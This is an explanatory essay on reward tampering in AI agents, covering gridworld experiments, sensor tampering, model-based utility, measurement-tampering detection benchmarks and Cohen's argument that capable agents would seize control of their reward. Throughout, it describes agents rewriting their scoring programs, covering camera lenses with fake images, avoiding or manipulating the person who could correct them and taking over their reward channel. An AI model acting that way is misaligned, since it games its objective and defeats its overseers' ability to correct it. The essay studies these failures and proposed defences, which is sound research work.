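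The reward function must also be uninformative about the world, meaning that seeing how it changes doesn't help the agent predict what will happen in the room. Otherwise, an anticipating agent might alter a parameter as an experiment, because the user's reaction could reveal something useful, such as which door the user comes through to repair the parameter. The indifferent agent doesn't have this motive, since it plans as if it won't observe its later reward functions.

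Finally, the reward function must depend only on states, so the score it gives the room at a future step can't depend on which reward function will be in force then. Suppose the robot's present program contained the instruction "give each room the score that the program installed at the time would give it". The robot would run its present program on each predicted room, as a current-reward-function agent should, but the scores would come from the later program. Rewriting that program to output 100 would again be worth 900.

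The agent only has to be able to run its present reward function on the states it predicts. It doesn't need the reward function to be clearly labelled in its world, which matters because a real robot's scoring program is an ordinary file on a computer. The labels on the gridworld's floor help the designers tell which of the agent's effects count as tampering.

### Building agents that work this way

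Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call this ability "query access" to the reward function, and report an experiment with agents that learn by trial and error. Their gridworld borrows a feature of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where words on the floor state the rules and the player can push the words around. The reward function starts out correct and rewards diamonds, but the agent can push a word to make it reward rocks instead, which are more numerous.

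The standard agent quickly learned to get more reward by tampering. The current-reward-function agent did not tamper. It collected less reward but was much better at collecting diamonds, so judging the two agents by reward alone would have favored the wrong one.

The successful agent learned one estimate of how many diamonds would end up in the goal area and another for rocks, rather than simulating the future in detail. The rule on the floor determined which estimate it maximised. If it pushed the word by accident, it could switch to rocks, so it resembled the indifferent agent. The researchers had already separated rocks from diamonds for it and specified how the words set the reward. Their experiment is good evidence that a learning agent can follow the principle when given this information, but it leaves open how an agent would get it in a less tidy world. Everitt and colleagues expect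 that most algorithms that learn a predictive model of their environment could be converted fairly easily, while those without one may be harder to convert.

An agent that learns its reward function from experience faces a further difficulty, because its present function is only an estimate that every new experience can change. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) treats each new experience as a proposed change to the agent. Before learning from it, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the experience and one without. It then predicts how each copy would behave and scores that behavior using its present estimates of reward and long-term value. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. To save computing time, the agent runs this check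 only when a reward differs noticeably from what it expected.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the filter on a version of rocks and diamonds where each diamond in the goal area earns +1 per step and each rock −1, but a switch changes the observed reward for a rock to +10. An ordinary learning agent exploited this. The agent with the filter rejected the experiences that would have taught it to push rocks, and finished with about the same true score as an agent trained on the true reward. They found the same pattern in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, with ten runs of each.

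They also showed that if the agent's estimate of a copy's true score is never off by more than ε, learning from an accepted experience can leave the copy at most 2ε worse off than if it hadn't learned from it. The filter can preserve a roughly correct goal, but the agent must already have acquired that goal and be able to estimate scores accurately. In the gridworlds, the researchers therefore first trained the agent in a version of the room with the switch removed. Without that clean data, an agent that sees +10 for a rock can't tell whether it has discovered something about the task or a way to cheat.

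### The easy problem of wireheading

Suppose two people go shopping, each with a list that says "bread and milk". One wants to come home with whatever is on the list, and the other wants bread and milk. If both cross out the items, the first can go home with nothing and be satisfied, but the second still has to buy bread and milk.

The AI researcher Abram Demski makes the same distinction between agents. A standard agent maximises whatever function is "the function in the utility module", so it can succeed by replacing that function. An observation-utility agent maximises the function that is in the module now, so it has nothing to gain from replacing it. This solves what Demski calls the "easy problem of wireheading". Demski's "hard problem" is how to give an agent a goal about what a person wants when nobody can write down the right function. Everitt has matched the easy problem to reward-function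 tampering, in the narrow sense of altering the scoring program, and the hard problem to feedback tampering.

This solution to the easy problem strongly supports the reference account. The standard agent and the current-reward-function agent can be in the same room, with the same tiles, and be equally able to predict what each action will do. They differ only in their objectives. The standard agent's objective is about the scores that later reward functions will give, while the current-reward-function agent's is about the states of the room. Under the three assumptions, only the standard agent's objective gives it a motive for wireheading. Designers could also encrypt a standard agent's reward function or keep it out of reach, but Everitt and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable agent would get around most such defences. A current-reward-function agent could be just as capable of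 getting around them, but it would have no reason to do so.

The second objective is better because the agent can no longer satisfy it by changing the scoring program, and this is a fact about what the objective refers to. A defender of the exploitation account can reply that both agents are finding the best answer to the objective they have, and that the designers simply wrote a better objective the second time. That is true, but it doesn't explain what makes the second objective better.

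But a goal can be about the world and still be the wrong goal. The anticipating agent in the gridworld wants real rocks in the goal area, not the reward it receives for them. It could easily step on the diamond tile and receive 3 points per step instead of 2, but it doesn't, because the result would be worse by its current reward function. It still fills the goal area with rocks and avoids the one person who could correct it, and a more capable version would probably be better at both.

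## What changes when the agent tampers with its sensors instead?

The current-reward-function agents scored the room itself. A real scoring program can't, because it only receives information about the room. The robot's program counts the diamonds in a camera image. If the robot tapes a photograph of four diamonds over the lens, the program correctly counts four in the image and outputs 4 at every step, even though the goal area is empty. This happens even if the program has no bug and nobody has altered it.

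Running the present program on predicted futures doesn't solve this problem. The robot predicts that the covered camera will send a picture of four diamonds, runs its present program on that picture and gets 4. Over the ten-step episode the photograph is worth 32, the same as it was to a robot that maximised the number in the register.

Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function. They imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

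### A second thing the agent can change

In their formal model, the observation at step t is

O_t = O(S_t; Θᴼ_t),

where S_t is the state of the room and Θᴼ_t describes how the important features of the room show up in the observation. The reward function computes the reward from the observations and actions so far. Taping up the photograph changes Θᴼ and leaves both the diamonds and the reward function as they were. The path that gives the agent a motive to tamper is

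A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

Fixing the reward function at its present version doesn't cut this path, because the path doesn't pass through the reward function. Fixing Θᴼ at its present value would be harder. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function is a program that takes a string of bits, so an agent can run it on any input. The relation between diamonds and pictures takes the state of the world as its input, and is much harder to query. The robot would have to learn that relation for itself.

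Another version of the rocks and diamonds gridworld illustrates the problem. The agent now sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to part of the lens, so the fake stays in view as the agent moves. A fifth visit clears all the fakes. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four positions with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

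One solution is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations instead of the latest picture. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that rewards only an agent that has followed that policy. In the gridworld, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and stops. This proves that a tamper-proof reward function can exist, but as Everitt and colleagues admit, designers who already knew the right policy could program it in directly. Their other solution, taken from Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the room.

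### Scoring the room instead of the picture

Hibbard starts with an everyday example. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, probably resting in the kitchen, and Hibbard judges them to be reasonably happy. The judgement comes from a mental model of the house, built from earlier observations, and not from anything Hibbard currently observes. Watching a film doesn't distort the model, because a viewer who knows the film is make-believe doesn't treat its events as real.

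An agent with a model-based utility function works in a similar way. From its history h of actions and observations, it infers the most probable model q of its environment. The model has hidden states z, such as "a diamond is in the goal area". The agent scores each possible state and weights the score by the state's probability:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over z.

Say a diamond in the goal area is worth 1 and an empty area 0. If the robot has just pushed a diamond in and the picture shows one, it might be 95% sure that the diamond is there, which gives a utility of 0.95. If the robot has just taped up a photograph of a diamond, the picture could be identical, but the robot knows where it came from, so the probability and the utility are both close to 0. The robot can tell the two cases apart only because the history includes its own actions as well as the picture.

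We can compare the two plans from the ten-step example, in which the photograph shows four diamonds and the only real diamond jams one time in five.

| Plan | Scored on predicted pictures | Scored on predicted rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the lens | 8 × 4 = 32 | 8 × 0 = 0 |
| Deliver the diamond | 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 | 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 |

Both robots expect the covered camera to send a picture of four diamonds and the room to contain none. The second robot scores the room rather than the picture.

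Hibbard showed by two worked examples that agents of this kind leave the delusion box alone, and offered no proof for a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general argument. If a utility function depends only on the underlying state of the world, and not on what the agent has done to its own observations, then the agent has no incentive to delude itself. (Hibbard objected in private correspondence that model-based utility functions are different in spirit from the ones in that argument.)

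### A reason to keep the lens clear

The second robot has no motive to cover the camera and usually has a motive to protect it. Suppose a clear view lets the robot notice a jammed diamond, free it and deliver it by step 6, which would still earn 5 points. Its expected total with a clear lens is then 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6. If the photograph slips over the lens just before the final push, the robot won't notice a jam and its expected total falls to 5.6, so the clear view is worth 1 point to it.

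One of Hibbard's examples has the same structure. The agent can directly observe a true-or-false variable in its environment. A coin toss sets the variable every fourth step, and it keeps its value in between. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches the variable's new value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its own observations, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. An agent scored on matching its observation instead of the variable would overwrite its observations, because it could make them match its action every time and average 1.

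An agent has no reason to protect its sensors once it has nothing left to learn from them. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without observing it. If diamonds never jammed, the robot could work just as well with its lens covered.

It also protects only the sensors the agent itself relies on. Suppose the robot has its own camera, and a second camera feeds a screen in the designers' office. If the designers send more diamonds whenever the goal area looks full, a robot that wants real diamonds there could have a good reason to fake the picture on their screen. It would be tampering with a sensor to bring about the outcome the designers wanted, at least as far as its goal describes that outcome.

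### Finding the diamond in the model

A model-based agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard argues that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, like a person who has a sensible goal but mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is fair, but a model could be good enough for nearly everything and still be wrong about one way of producing false pictures. Abram Demski divides the delusion box problem into an easy and a hard version, as he did with wireheading. In the easy version, the agent's model correctly represents the box as a delusion box. A model-based agent won't plan to use it, and if it enters by accident and knows that it has, it won't count the results as success. In the hard version, the agent's model is imperfect, as every real model is, and the agent mistakes a delusion box for a genuine way of getting diamonds.

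Designers also have to identify which part of the model is the diamond, but they must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard therefore has them write a specification, such as a description or a set of images, and the agent looks for something in its model that matches. In Hibbard's other example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. In general, there could be several matches, or there could be none, and then the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work.

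This seems the weakest part of the proposal, because a specification made of images has an obvious unwanted match in the camera's picture. The robot's model must predict what the camera will send, so it represents the picture as well as the room. If the specification attaches to the picture, the robot will still compute its utility from its model, as Hibbard recommends, but the photograph will be worth 32 again. Model-based utility therefore allows a goal to be about the diamond but doesn't ensure it.

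A reward function that matches the agent's predictive model can also stop matching it later. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that is 90% sure of one state rather than another. One predictive model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches from the first model to the second without changing its reward function, the function will reward the opposite behaviour. An anticipating agent may therefore try to stop its predictive model from changing, though it could instead update its reward function to match. An indifferent agent has no such motive, as long as its reward function is fixed and its predictive model affects the world only through its actions. Even then, Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may find beliefs that the function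 wrongly counts as success.

The beliefs must also contain information about the real diamonds. A model that only has to predict observations need not track real diamonds unless they affect some observation it might receive. In the gridworld they do, because the view starts out clean and the agent can clear away the fakes.

### Looking for the diamond inside a language model

Whether anyone can find such a variable in a trained network is partly an empirical question. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets to test it. Each example has a true-or-false outcome and several measurements of that outcome. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of the outcome without using ground-truth labels from cases where tampering could occur.

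The simplest dataset consists of short Python programs that act on a "vault", a list that starts out containing a diamond. A protector and a robber each make some changes, and then three measurements are taken of the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program the robber takes the diamond, but an equally hard rock stays behind and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements, so all three come out positive with no diamond in the vault. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the diamond is still there.

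The training data for the vault contained 5,000 trusted programs, simple enough to rule out tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% were real positives and 10% were fake positives, but the detectors had no labels distinguishing the two. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The third column below uses the same kind of score for how well the model predicted individual measurements.

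| Dataset | Outcome and measurements | Predicting measurements | Telling real from fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond there? Shine, hardness and description | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Does an AI in a story make its target profit? Three checks by an auditor | 0.92 | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
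| Text properties | Does a text meet a condition? Three features of a rewritten version | 0.84 | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? Its test results | 0.77 | No technique beat the baselines |

The ceiling was a probe, a small classifier that the researchers attached to the model's internal activity and trained on the true labels. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how close the other techniques came to this ceiling for the vault. They describe the techniques as nearly matching it in their discussion but as falling far short of it when they report the results.

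The technique that did best on most of the datasets relies on examples of tampering that only partly succeeded. If the shine measurement is positive and the hardness measurement is negative, tampering has probably occurred. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish such inconsistent cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also recognise tampering that had succeeded completely. *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the team's own forum summary, gives the example of two cameras whose footage doesn't match because an AI has hacked only one of them. The summary says the technique is likely to be useful in practice but isn't robust. It needs several measurements that can disagree, and it can't distinguish an AI that tampers with the measurements from one that protects them against someone else's tampering.

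These results come from models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about what larger models represent. The researchers also planted the tampering themselves. No model had learned to tamper, and none was under pressure to evade the detector, as a robot rewarded for passing it would be.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposes a different approach that avoids naming the diamond. It starts with cases where a diamond appears on camera because it really stayed in the vault, then checks whether a model's prediction in a new case holds for the same reason. If a robber covers the camera, the picture looks the same, but the usual explanation, that light is reflecting off a stable object, no longer applies. Even an atom-for-atom replica would count as a different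 reason. When ARC proposed this approach, it had no adequate definition of an "explanation".

Later tests of the approach have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many detectors on models deliberately trained to have quirks. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how far trusted data can account for a model's behaviour on a new input. It scored at least 0.98 at detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a planted trigger, in language models. This is a strong result, but on a related problem. ARC considers backdoors a clean test case, but much more artificial than the difference between a diamond in the room and a camera that falsely shows one.

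When no training example separates the right concept from a shortcut, the training data doesn't determine which one a network should learn. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case that learns several concepts that fit the data but disagree on new inputs. For the robot, these might be "diamond in the area" and "diamond in the picture", and somebody still has to choose between them.

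### Wrong goal, wrong belief or wrong sensor

Suppose the self-driving car has stopped on the wrong street while its receiver shows that it has arrived. If the receiver failed by itself, the car has a false belief and will drive on once a passenger convinces it of the mistake. If the car triggered the bug on purpose, it has no false belief to correct. The reference account explains this second case well, because the car's goal is about the reading, and the reading satisfies that goal.

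A third car has an accurate receiver and actually drives to the coordinates it was given, but these are on the motorway behind the passenger's house. Its designers chose a poor measure of arrival. The diamond robot would be in a similar position if its camera couldn't tell diamonds from cut glass and it had learned the goal of having sparkling objects in the goal area. It would fill the area with glass and have no reason to use the photograph. Its goal would still be about the room rather than a signal.

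The three faults need different repairs. Better information corrects the false belief. A better sensor, such as a scale under the goal area, would help designers train a robot that distinguishes glass from diamonds. Neither will fix a robot whose goal is about the readings, because a scale only adds a second reading for it to fake. The exploitation account groups the robot that pursues glass with the robot that pursues pictures because the designers chose a bad input in both cases, but only the robot that pursues pictures will cover the lens.

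Some cases fit none of these descriptions. If a robot's picture and the room have never differed, the robot may have only one variable for both, like the magnetic bacteria. Once it has seen the photograph fall off and reveal an empty goal area, it will need two variables, and its goal will have to attach to one of them.

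## Can an agent learn from feedback which outcome the feedback was about?

For most tasks nobody can write a good description of the outcome, so designers reward the agent when things go well and leave it to work out what earned the reward. But while its camera is accurate, the robot can't tell from its rewards whether they were for the diamond or for the camera's picture of it, and more rewards of the same kind won't help. The remedies researchers have proposed all rely on something besides the feedback, such as a prior belief about what people want or a place where the agent can trust its sensors.

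### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. They find that it can never "disambiguate the message from the referent", where the message is the reward and the referent is whatever the designers meant the reward to indicate. Cohen explains the reasoning in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

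Cohen's example assumes away the problem of measuring what people want. In it, a magic box has a screen that always correctly shows how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent doesn't know how the world works, so it has to learn how its actions change the reward.

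The agent could explain its past rewards in at least two ways. The reward might equal the number on the box (the box hypothesis) or the number the camera captures (the camera hypothesis). Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, and mentions others, such as the number that travels down the wire once the program has read the digits. If nothing has ever come between the screen and the lens, both hypotheses fit every past reward.

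Cohen uses six assumptions to get from this tie to an agent that seizes control of its reward.

| Assumption | A case where it might fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A narrow system that does one task without working out what earns reward |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent that plans for the worst plausible case |
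| 3. Its prior doesn't favour the box hypothesis enormously | A chess program |
| 4. Experiments are cheap | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5. Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| 6. It can beat less capable opponents wherever winning is possible | An agent no more capable than the people guarding it |

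Under the first four assumptions, the agent will test its hypotheses. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a piece of paper marked 0.9 in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, so it drops the box hypothesis. From then on, its best plan is to control the camera's input and stop anyone from interfering. The last two assumptions allow it to do both.

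In this test, the reward will always match the camera's reading when that reading differs from the screen, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera. The reward could match the screen instead only if it reached the agent by another route, and then the agent could form a new hypothesis about that route.

The designers might try to tell the agent that the paper doesn't count. Cohen considers a button that they press to mean "this is not your real reward". The agent can explain the button by supposing that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing it. This complicates the camera hypothesis but not the box hypothesis, so enough such additions might lead the agent to ignore the camera hypothesis. Cohen would like people to investigate whether this could work. But the button's message can't refute the camera hypothesis, because it is one more signal for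 the agent to explain. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that if an agent concludes that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, "no observation can refute that".

Learning from people's behaviour instead of a reward number doesn't remove the difficulty. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers people's goal from what they do and then pursues that goal itself. The people may have been trying to live well, but their actions also reliably caused a record of human actions to appear in the agent's computer, and the agent might infer that producing this record was their goal. It would then have a reason to take over the computer and keep producing such records. Cohen thinks an agent might find this hypothesis less plausible from the start than the camera hypothesis.

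### How much depends on the prior

The third assumption carries most of the weight. To see how strong a prior would have to be to prevent the test, suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and control of the camera would earn 1. The test costs one step's honest reward, 0.6. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of p and will act for n more steps after the test, the test has an expected benefit of p × 0.4 × n. It is therefore worth running if

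p × 0.4 × n > 0.6, or p > 1.5/n.

An agent with five steps left should run the test only if p is above 0.3. With a thousand steps left, the threshold is 0.0015, and with a million it is 0.0000015. Even a prior of a billion to one against the camera hypothesis would deter only an agent that planned less than about 1.5 billion steps ahead. (This calculation assumes that the agent will certainly gain control if the camera hypothesis is true. A risk of failure or of being switched off would raise the threshold.)

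Cohen thinks a chess program could have a prior this strong in favor of "I get reward when I win", which is a very simple hypothesis. The alternative is that the program is on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a game of chess and sends a reward when it judges that the program has won. It is also hard to imagine pawn moves that would distinguish the two hypotheses. But an agent that does general work in the world already needs to understand computers and cameras, so the hypothesis that its reward depends on what a camera records adds little to what it must represent.

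That is a reasonable but unproven guess about simplicity. Training tends to produce some solutions over others that fit the same data, and this inductive bias may not match what a person finds simple. The argument also depends on the agent trying to maximise its reward, which a trained system may not do.

Most of Cohen's proposed remedies break one of the other assumptions. An agent that cares only about the next hour of reward has little time to make up the reward it loses by experimenting. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by its worst outcome under any hypothesis the agent finds plausible. Covering the lens would be worthless if the box hypothesis were true, so this agent leaves the lens alone. It asks a human mentor to act when all its options look bad. Both agents could still think their reward comes from the camera. They behave well because they don't act on that hypothesis, and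 they haven't learned from their feedback that the box is what matters.

### Bridges and labels

Cohen's agent correctly infers that the camera determines the number it receives, but its designers wanted it to infer which outcome the number was about. Perhaps they could avoid this mix-up by first having the agent learn how the world works, without any goal, and then showing it which situations they want.

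Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) considers a system that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. In the simplest version, a network learns to distinguish camera images of successful bridge-building from all other images. The system could get the network to classify its images as successes by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Its trainers could add examples of televisions in front of cameras and label them as failures, but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the network stays fixed.

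Demski calls the better version model-utility learning. Like Hibbard's agents, the system scores its model of the world instead of its observations, but a classifier learns from the labelled examples which situations in the model count as bridge-building. The system can reject a trick that its trainers never thought of, because the trick doesn't involve building a bridge. If the system's model of physics changes, it can relearn the classifier from the original examples.

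But the concept "what humans label as building bridges" also fits those examples. Demski means the physical situations that people recorded as training examples for this system and marked as positive, not whatever people would call a bridge if asked. This concept always fits the labels at least as well as the intended concept, and it can fit them better. If the trainers mislabel 10 of 1,000 examples, the intended concept matches 990 labels, while the label concept matches all 1,000.

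Negative examples can't rule out the label concept, in which a bridge is anything people labelled as a bridge. That would take an example that people labelled as a bridge but that isn't one, and the trainers would have to label it negative. As Demski puts it, you can't label an example as both positive and negative. A system with the label concept might therefore add a positively labelled picture of a bridge to its training records instead of building a bridge across the river.

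This is closely related to Demski's hard problem of wireheading, which remains even if an agent scores its plans with its present utility function. That function can include uncertainty about what a person wants, but somebody still has to define "how much the human likes the plan", and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. If it refers to the person's future answers, for instance, the agent can manipulate the person. Scoring plans with the present function doesn't prevent this, because that function gives the agent a reason to do so.

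Demski suggests asking people to judge made-up cases. The trainers might describe an imaginary world where a bridge crosses a river and nobody is around to label anything. If a person says this counts as building a bridge, their answer contradicts the concept "people in that world labelled it as a bridge". The person's judgement would then make the goal refer to real bridges.

For this to work, the system has to treat the answer as a fact about the imaginary world. Otherwise it could learn the concept "descriptions that my trainers approve of", which also fits the answers. Demski's version has the system anticipate people's feedback on its hypotheses as it chooses among them, but leaves the details open. It also requires the system to explain what it has learned in terms people can understand, which Demski calls "its own pandora's box". If the system can only describe an imaginary room as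 a list of ten thousand numbers, its designers can't tell whether there is a diamond in it.

### Rewards that may be false everywhere

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the problem a mathematical form. They start with a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the agent moves between states by taking actions. Every state s has a true reward, Ṙ(s), which reflects what the designers want. The agent sees only an observed reward,

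R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where C_s is a corruption function that can be different in each state. In a state with an honest sensor, it leaves the true reward unchanged. One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, C_s turns every true reward into 1.

This is harder than learning from noisy rewards. Ordinary noise averages out if the robot returns to the same place often enough, but the shower gives it a reward of 1 on every visit.

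"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than it would if it knew the true rewards and acted optimally. By its no-free-lunch theorem, if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, then no policy, even one that learns, can have a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst policy.

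The proof pairs each possible world with its mirror image. Suppose the diamond robot can spend its time where it delivers real diamonds or where a photograph covers its lens, and it observes a reward of 1 in both places.

| | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering diamonds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Behind the photograph | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot's observations are identical in A and B, so it will behave the same way in both. If it spends 70 of 100 steps delivering diamonds, it earns 70 in A and 30 in B. The two totals always sum to 100, so it will earn 50 or less in at least one of the worlds, even though the best policy for that world would earn 100. We think world B is absurd because we know what the designers want, but the robot doesn't have that information and can't get it from its observations.

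Everitt and colleagues proved that, in some families of environments, an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward does no better than an ordinary reward maximiser. This holds even when only a limited number of states are corrupt, the agent can never get trapped, it can stay in any state it likes, and many states have a high true reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, both agents can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 per step in the long run. After exploring everywhere, the agent settles in the state that seems best, but that state is the worst one in another world that produces exactly the same observations.

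### Hearing about one place from another

Both agents fail because they can learn the reward of a state only by being in it. If a state corrupts the sensor and so appears to have a high reward, the agent has no other way to check that reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, where an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. For example, the robot might be in a laboratory with nothing on its lens when its supervisor tells it the value of a state where a photograph covers the lens and the goal area is empty. The photograph can't distort this feedback because it isn't on the lens when the robot receives it.

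They prove that the agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if, for each state, it can get feedback from a state that the designers have made safe from corruption. It can also do so if at most q states are corrupt and it can get feedback about each state from more than 2q states and take a majority vote. If at most one state is corrupt, for example, three are enough. If two of them give the covered lens a value of 0 and the third gives it 4, the true value must be 0, because the two that agree can't both be corrupt.

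Several existing methods provide feedback of this kind. A supervisor can occasionally evaluate a situation carefully, and a person's choices reveal something about the states they lead to. An agent can also learn values from stories, which describe situations it has never been in. Such an agent could still look for a state where it hears only stories that praise it, but it will also have heard other stories elsewhere.

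In this framework, the agent relies on its designers' knowledge of which places are safe, or of how many are corrupt, to relate the feedback to the outcome. It can't get that knowledge from the feedback. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that without such an assumption, the agent can't distinguish a world where no reports are corrupt from one where all of them are corrupt in a consistent way.

They also assume that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the report, not on what the report is about. That is plausible for a photograph placed over a lens, but much less plausible for a supervisor who can't tell diamonds from cut glass. The supervisor will make the same mistake wherever the robot is, and a majority vote will confirm it. Decoupled feedback also doesn't rule out Demski's label concept, "what my supervisor rates highly", because that concept fits the reports from every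 location.

### Treating reward as evidence about what people want

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* instead restricts the actions an agent may take. Its agent begins with a prior over utility functions on states of the world and uses the rewards it receives to learn which one is true. If it receives a reward of 1 in some state, it concludes that the state is worth 1.

Without a restriction, this agent tampers exactly as a reward maximiser would. If it predicts that a state will give it a reward of 1, it also predicts that it will come to believe the state is worth 1, so its expected utility always equals its expected reward. For example, an agent learning chess might think there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. It can keep the game in a neutral position worth 0, or lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show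 1. It would then conclude that losing is worth 1, so it prefers to lose and rig the sensor.

The solution is to allow only actions that preserve consistency, meaning that in every state the action might lead to, the rewards the agent expects to see match what its current beliefs about utility predict. In the chess example, those beliefs give a one-third chance of seeing a reward of 1 after a loss, but the rigged sensor would show 1 for certain, so the agent may not rig it. The agent then values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and keeps the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it sees, just as you can learn whether there is milk in the fridge by looking, even though deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate.

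In a simulation with 20 states, a standard agent always chose a state where the sensor falsely showed the highest reward. The restricted agent knew of two states where the sensor was accurate, and used them to infer a prior over ten utility functions. Under most settings, the restriction then allowed it to choose only states where the sensor was accurate.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that the sensors are honest unless the agent tampers with them, and that the designers can supply a suitable prior. The prior ties the agent's goal to the outcome, and it is hard to get right. The sensor is part of the world, so "a state is good if the sensor shows 1" is also a utility function over states, and the paper's appendix notes that some utility functions may assign high utility to self-delusion itself. If the prior gives such functions much weight,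 an agent could tamper with the sensor because it thinks people want it to. The designers have to rule these functions out, which is much the same task as giving Cohen's agent a strong prior for the box hypothesis.

### Learning that the agent can't steer

In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues examine *uninfluenceable* learning processes, in which nothing the agent does can change which reward function it expects to end up with. The agent can act to learn the reward function sooner, but it can't plan to steer its learning toward one that is easier to satisfy.

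In one design, direct learning, the agent's objective is the reward function that the user intends. The agent never sees this function and treats whatever the user tells it as evidence about it. In the rocks and diamonds gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy will go straight to the user, learn that diamonds are good and collect them. It would ignore an unreliable source in the same room.

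To learn from a message what the user wants, the agent needs to know how probable that message would be if the user wanted diamonds and if the user wanted rocks. Suppose the agent initially considers both equally likely, and a message asking for rocks is nine times as likely to come from a user who wants rocks as from one who wants diamonds. After receiving the message, the agent should be 90% sure that the user wants rocks. But if a jammed key sent the message, the agent should stay at 50%. The designers have to specify these probabilities, because the agent can't learn them from experience without comparing messages with the user's actual wishes, which it never gets to do.

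An agent might interpret feedback by assuming that the user acts more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't hold for data the agent has tampered with, which needn't look like anyone's rational behaviour. Distrusting genuine feedback is also dangerous, because an agent that wrongly judges a correction to be uninformative will ignore it. Even an agent with the right probabilities might forcefully interrogate the user to find out more.

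Another design uses a counterfactual reward function. The agent predicts what reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy from the start, and then optimises that function. In the gridworld, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. From experience, the agent predicts that the user would then have set the program to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It gains nothing by avoiding the user, since that wouldn't change what the user would have done under the safe policy.

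The designers don't have to specify how messages relate to wishes in this design, but they do have to choose a safe policy. The agent must also be able to learn how the user responds, which works only if the user would respond the same way in the imagined case as in the real one. The agent may ignore a genuine correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process, so that the user could switch this kind of learning off if it caused problems.

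The counterfactual agent's goal depends on which program the user would have installed, and users make mistakes even when nobody manipulates them. If the user would have installed a program that counts diamonds in a camera image, the robot will optimise that program and will again rate covering the lens as a good plan.

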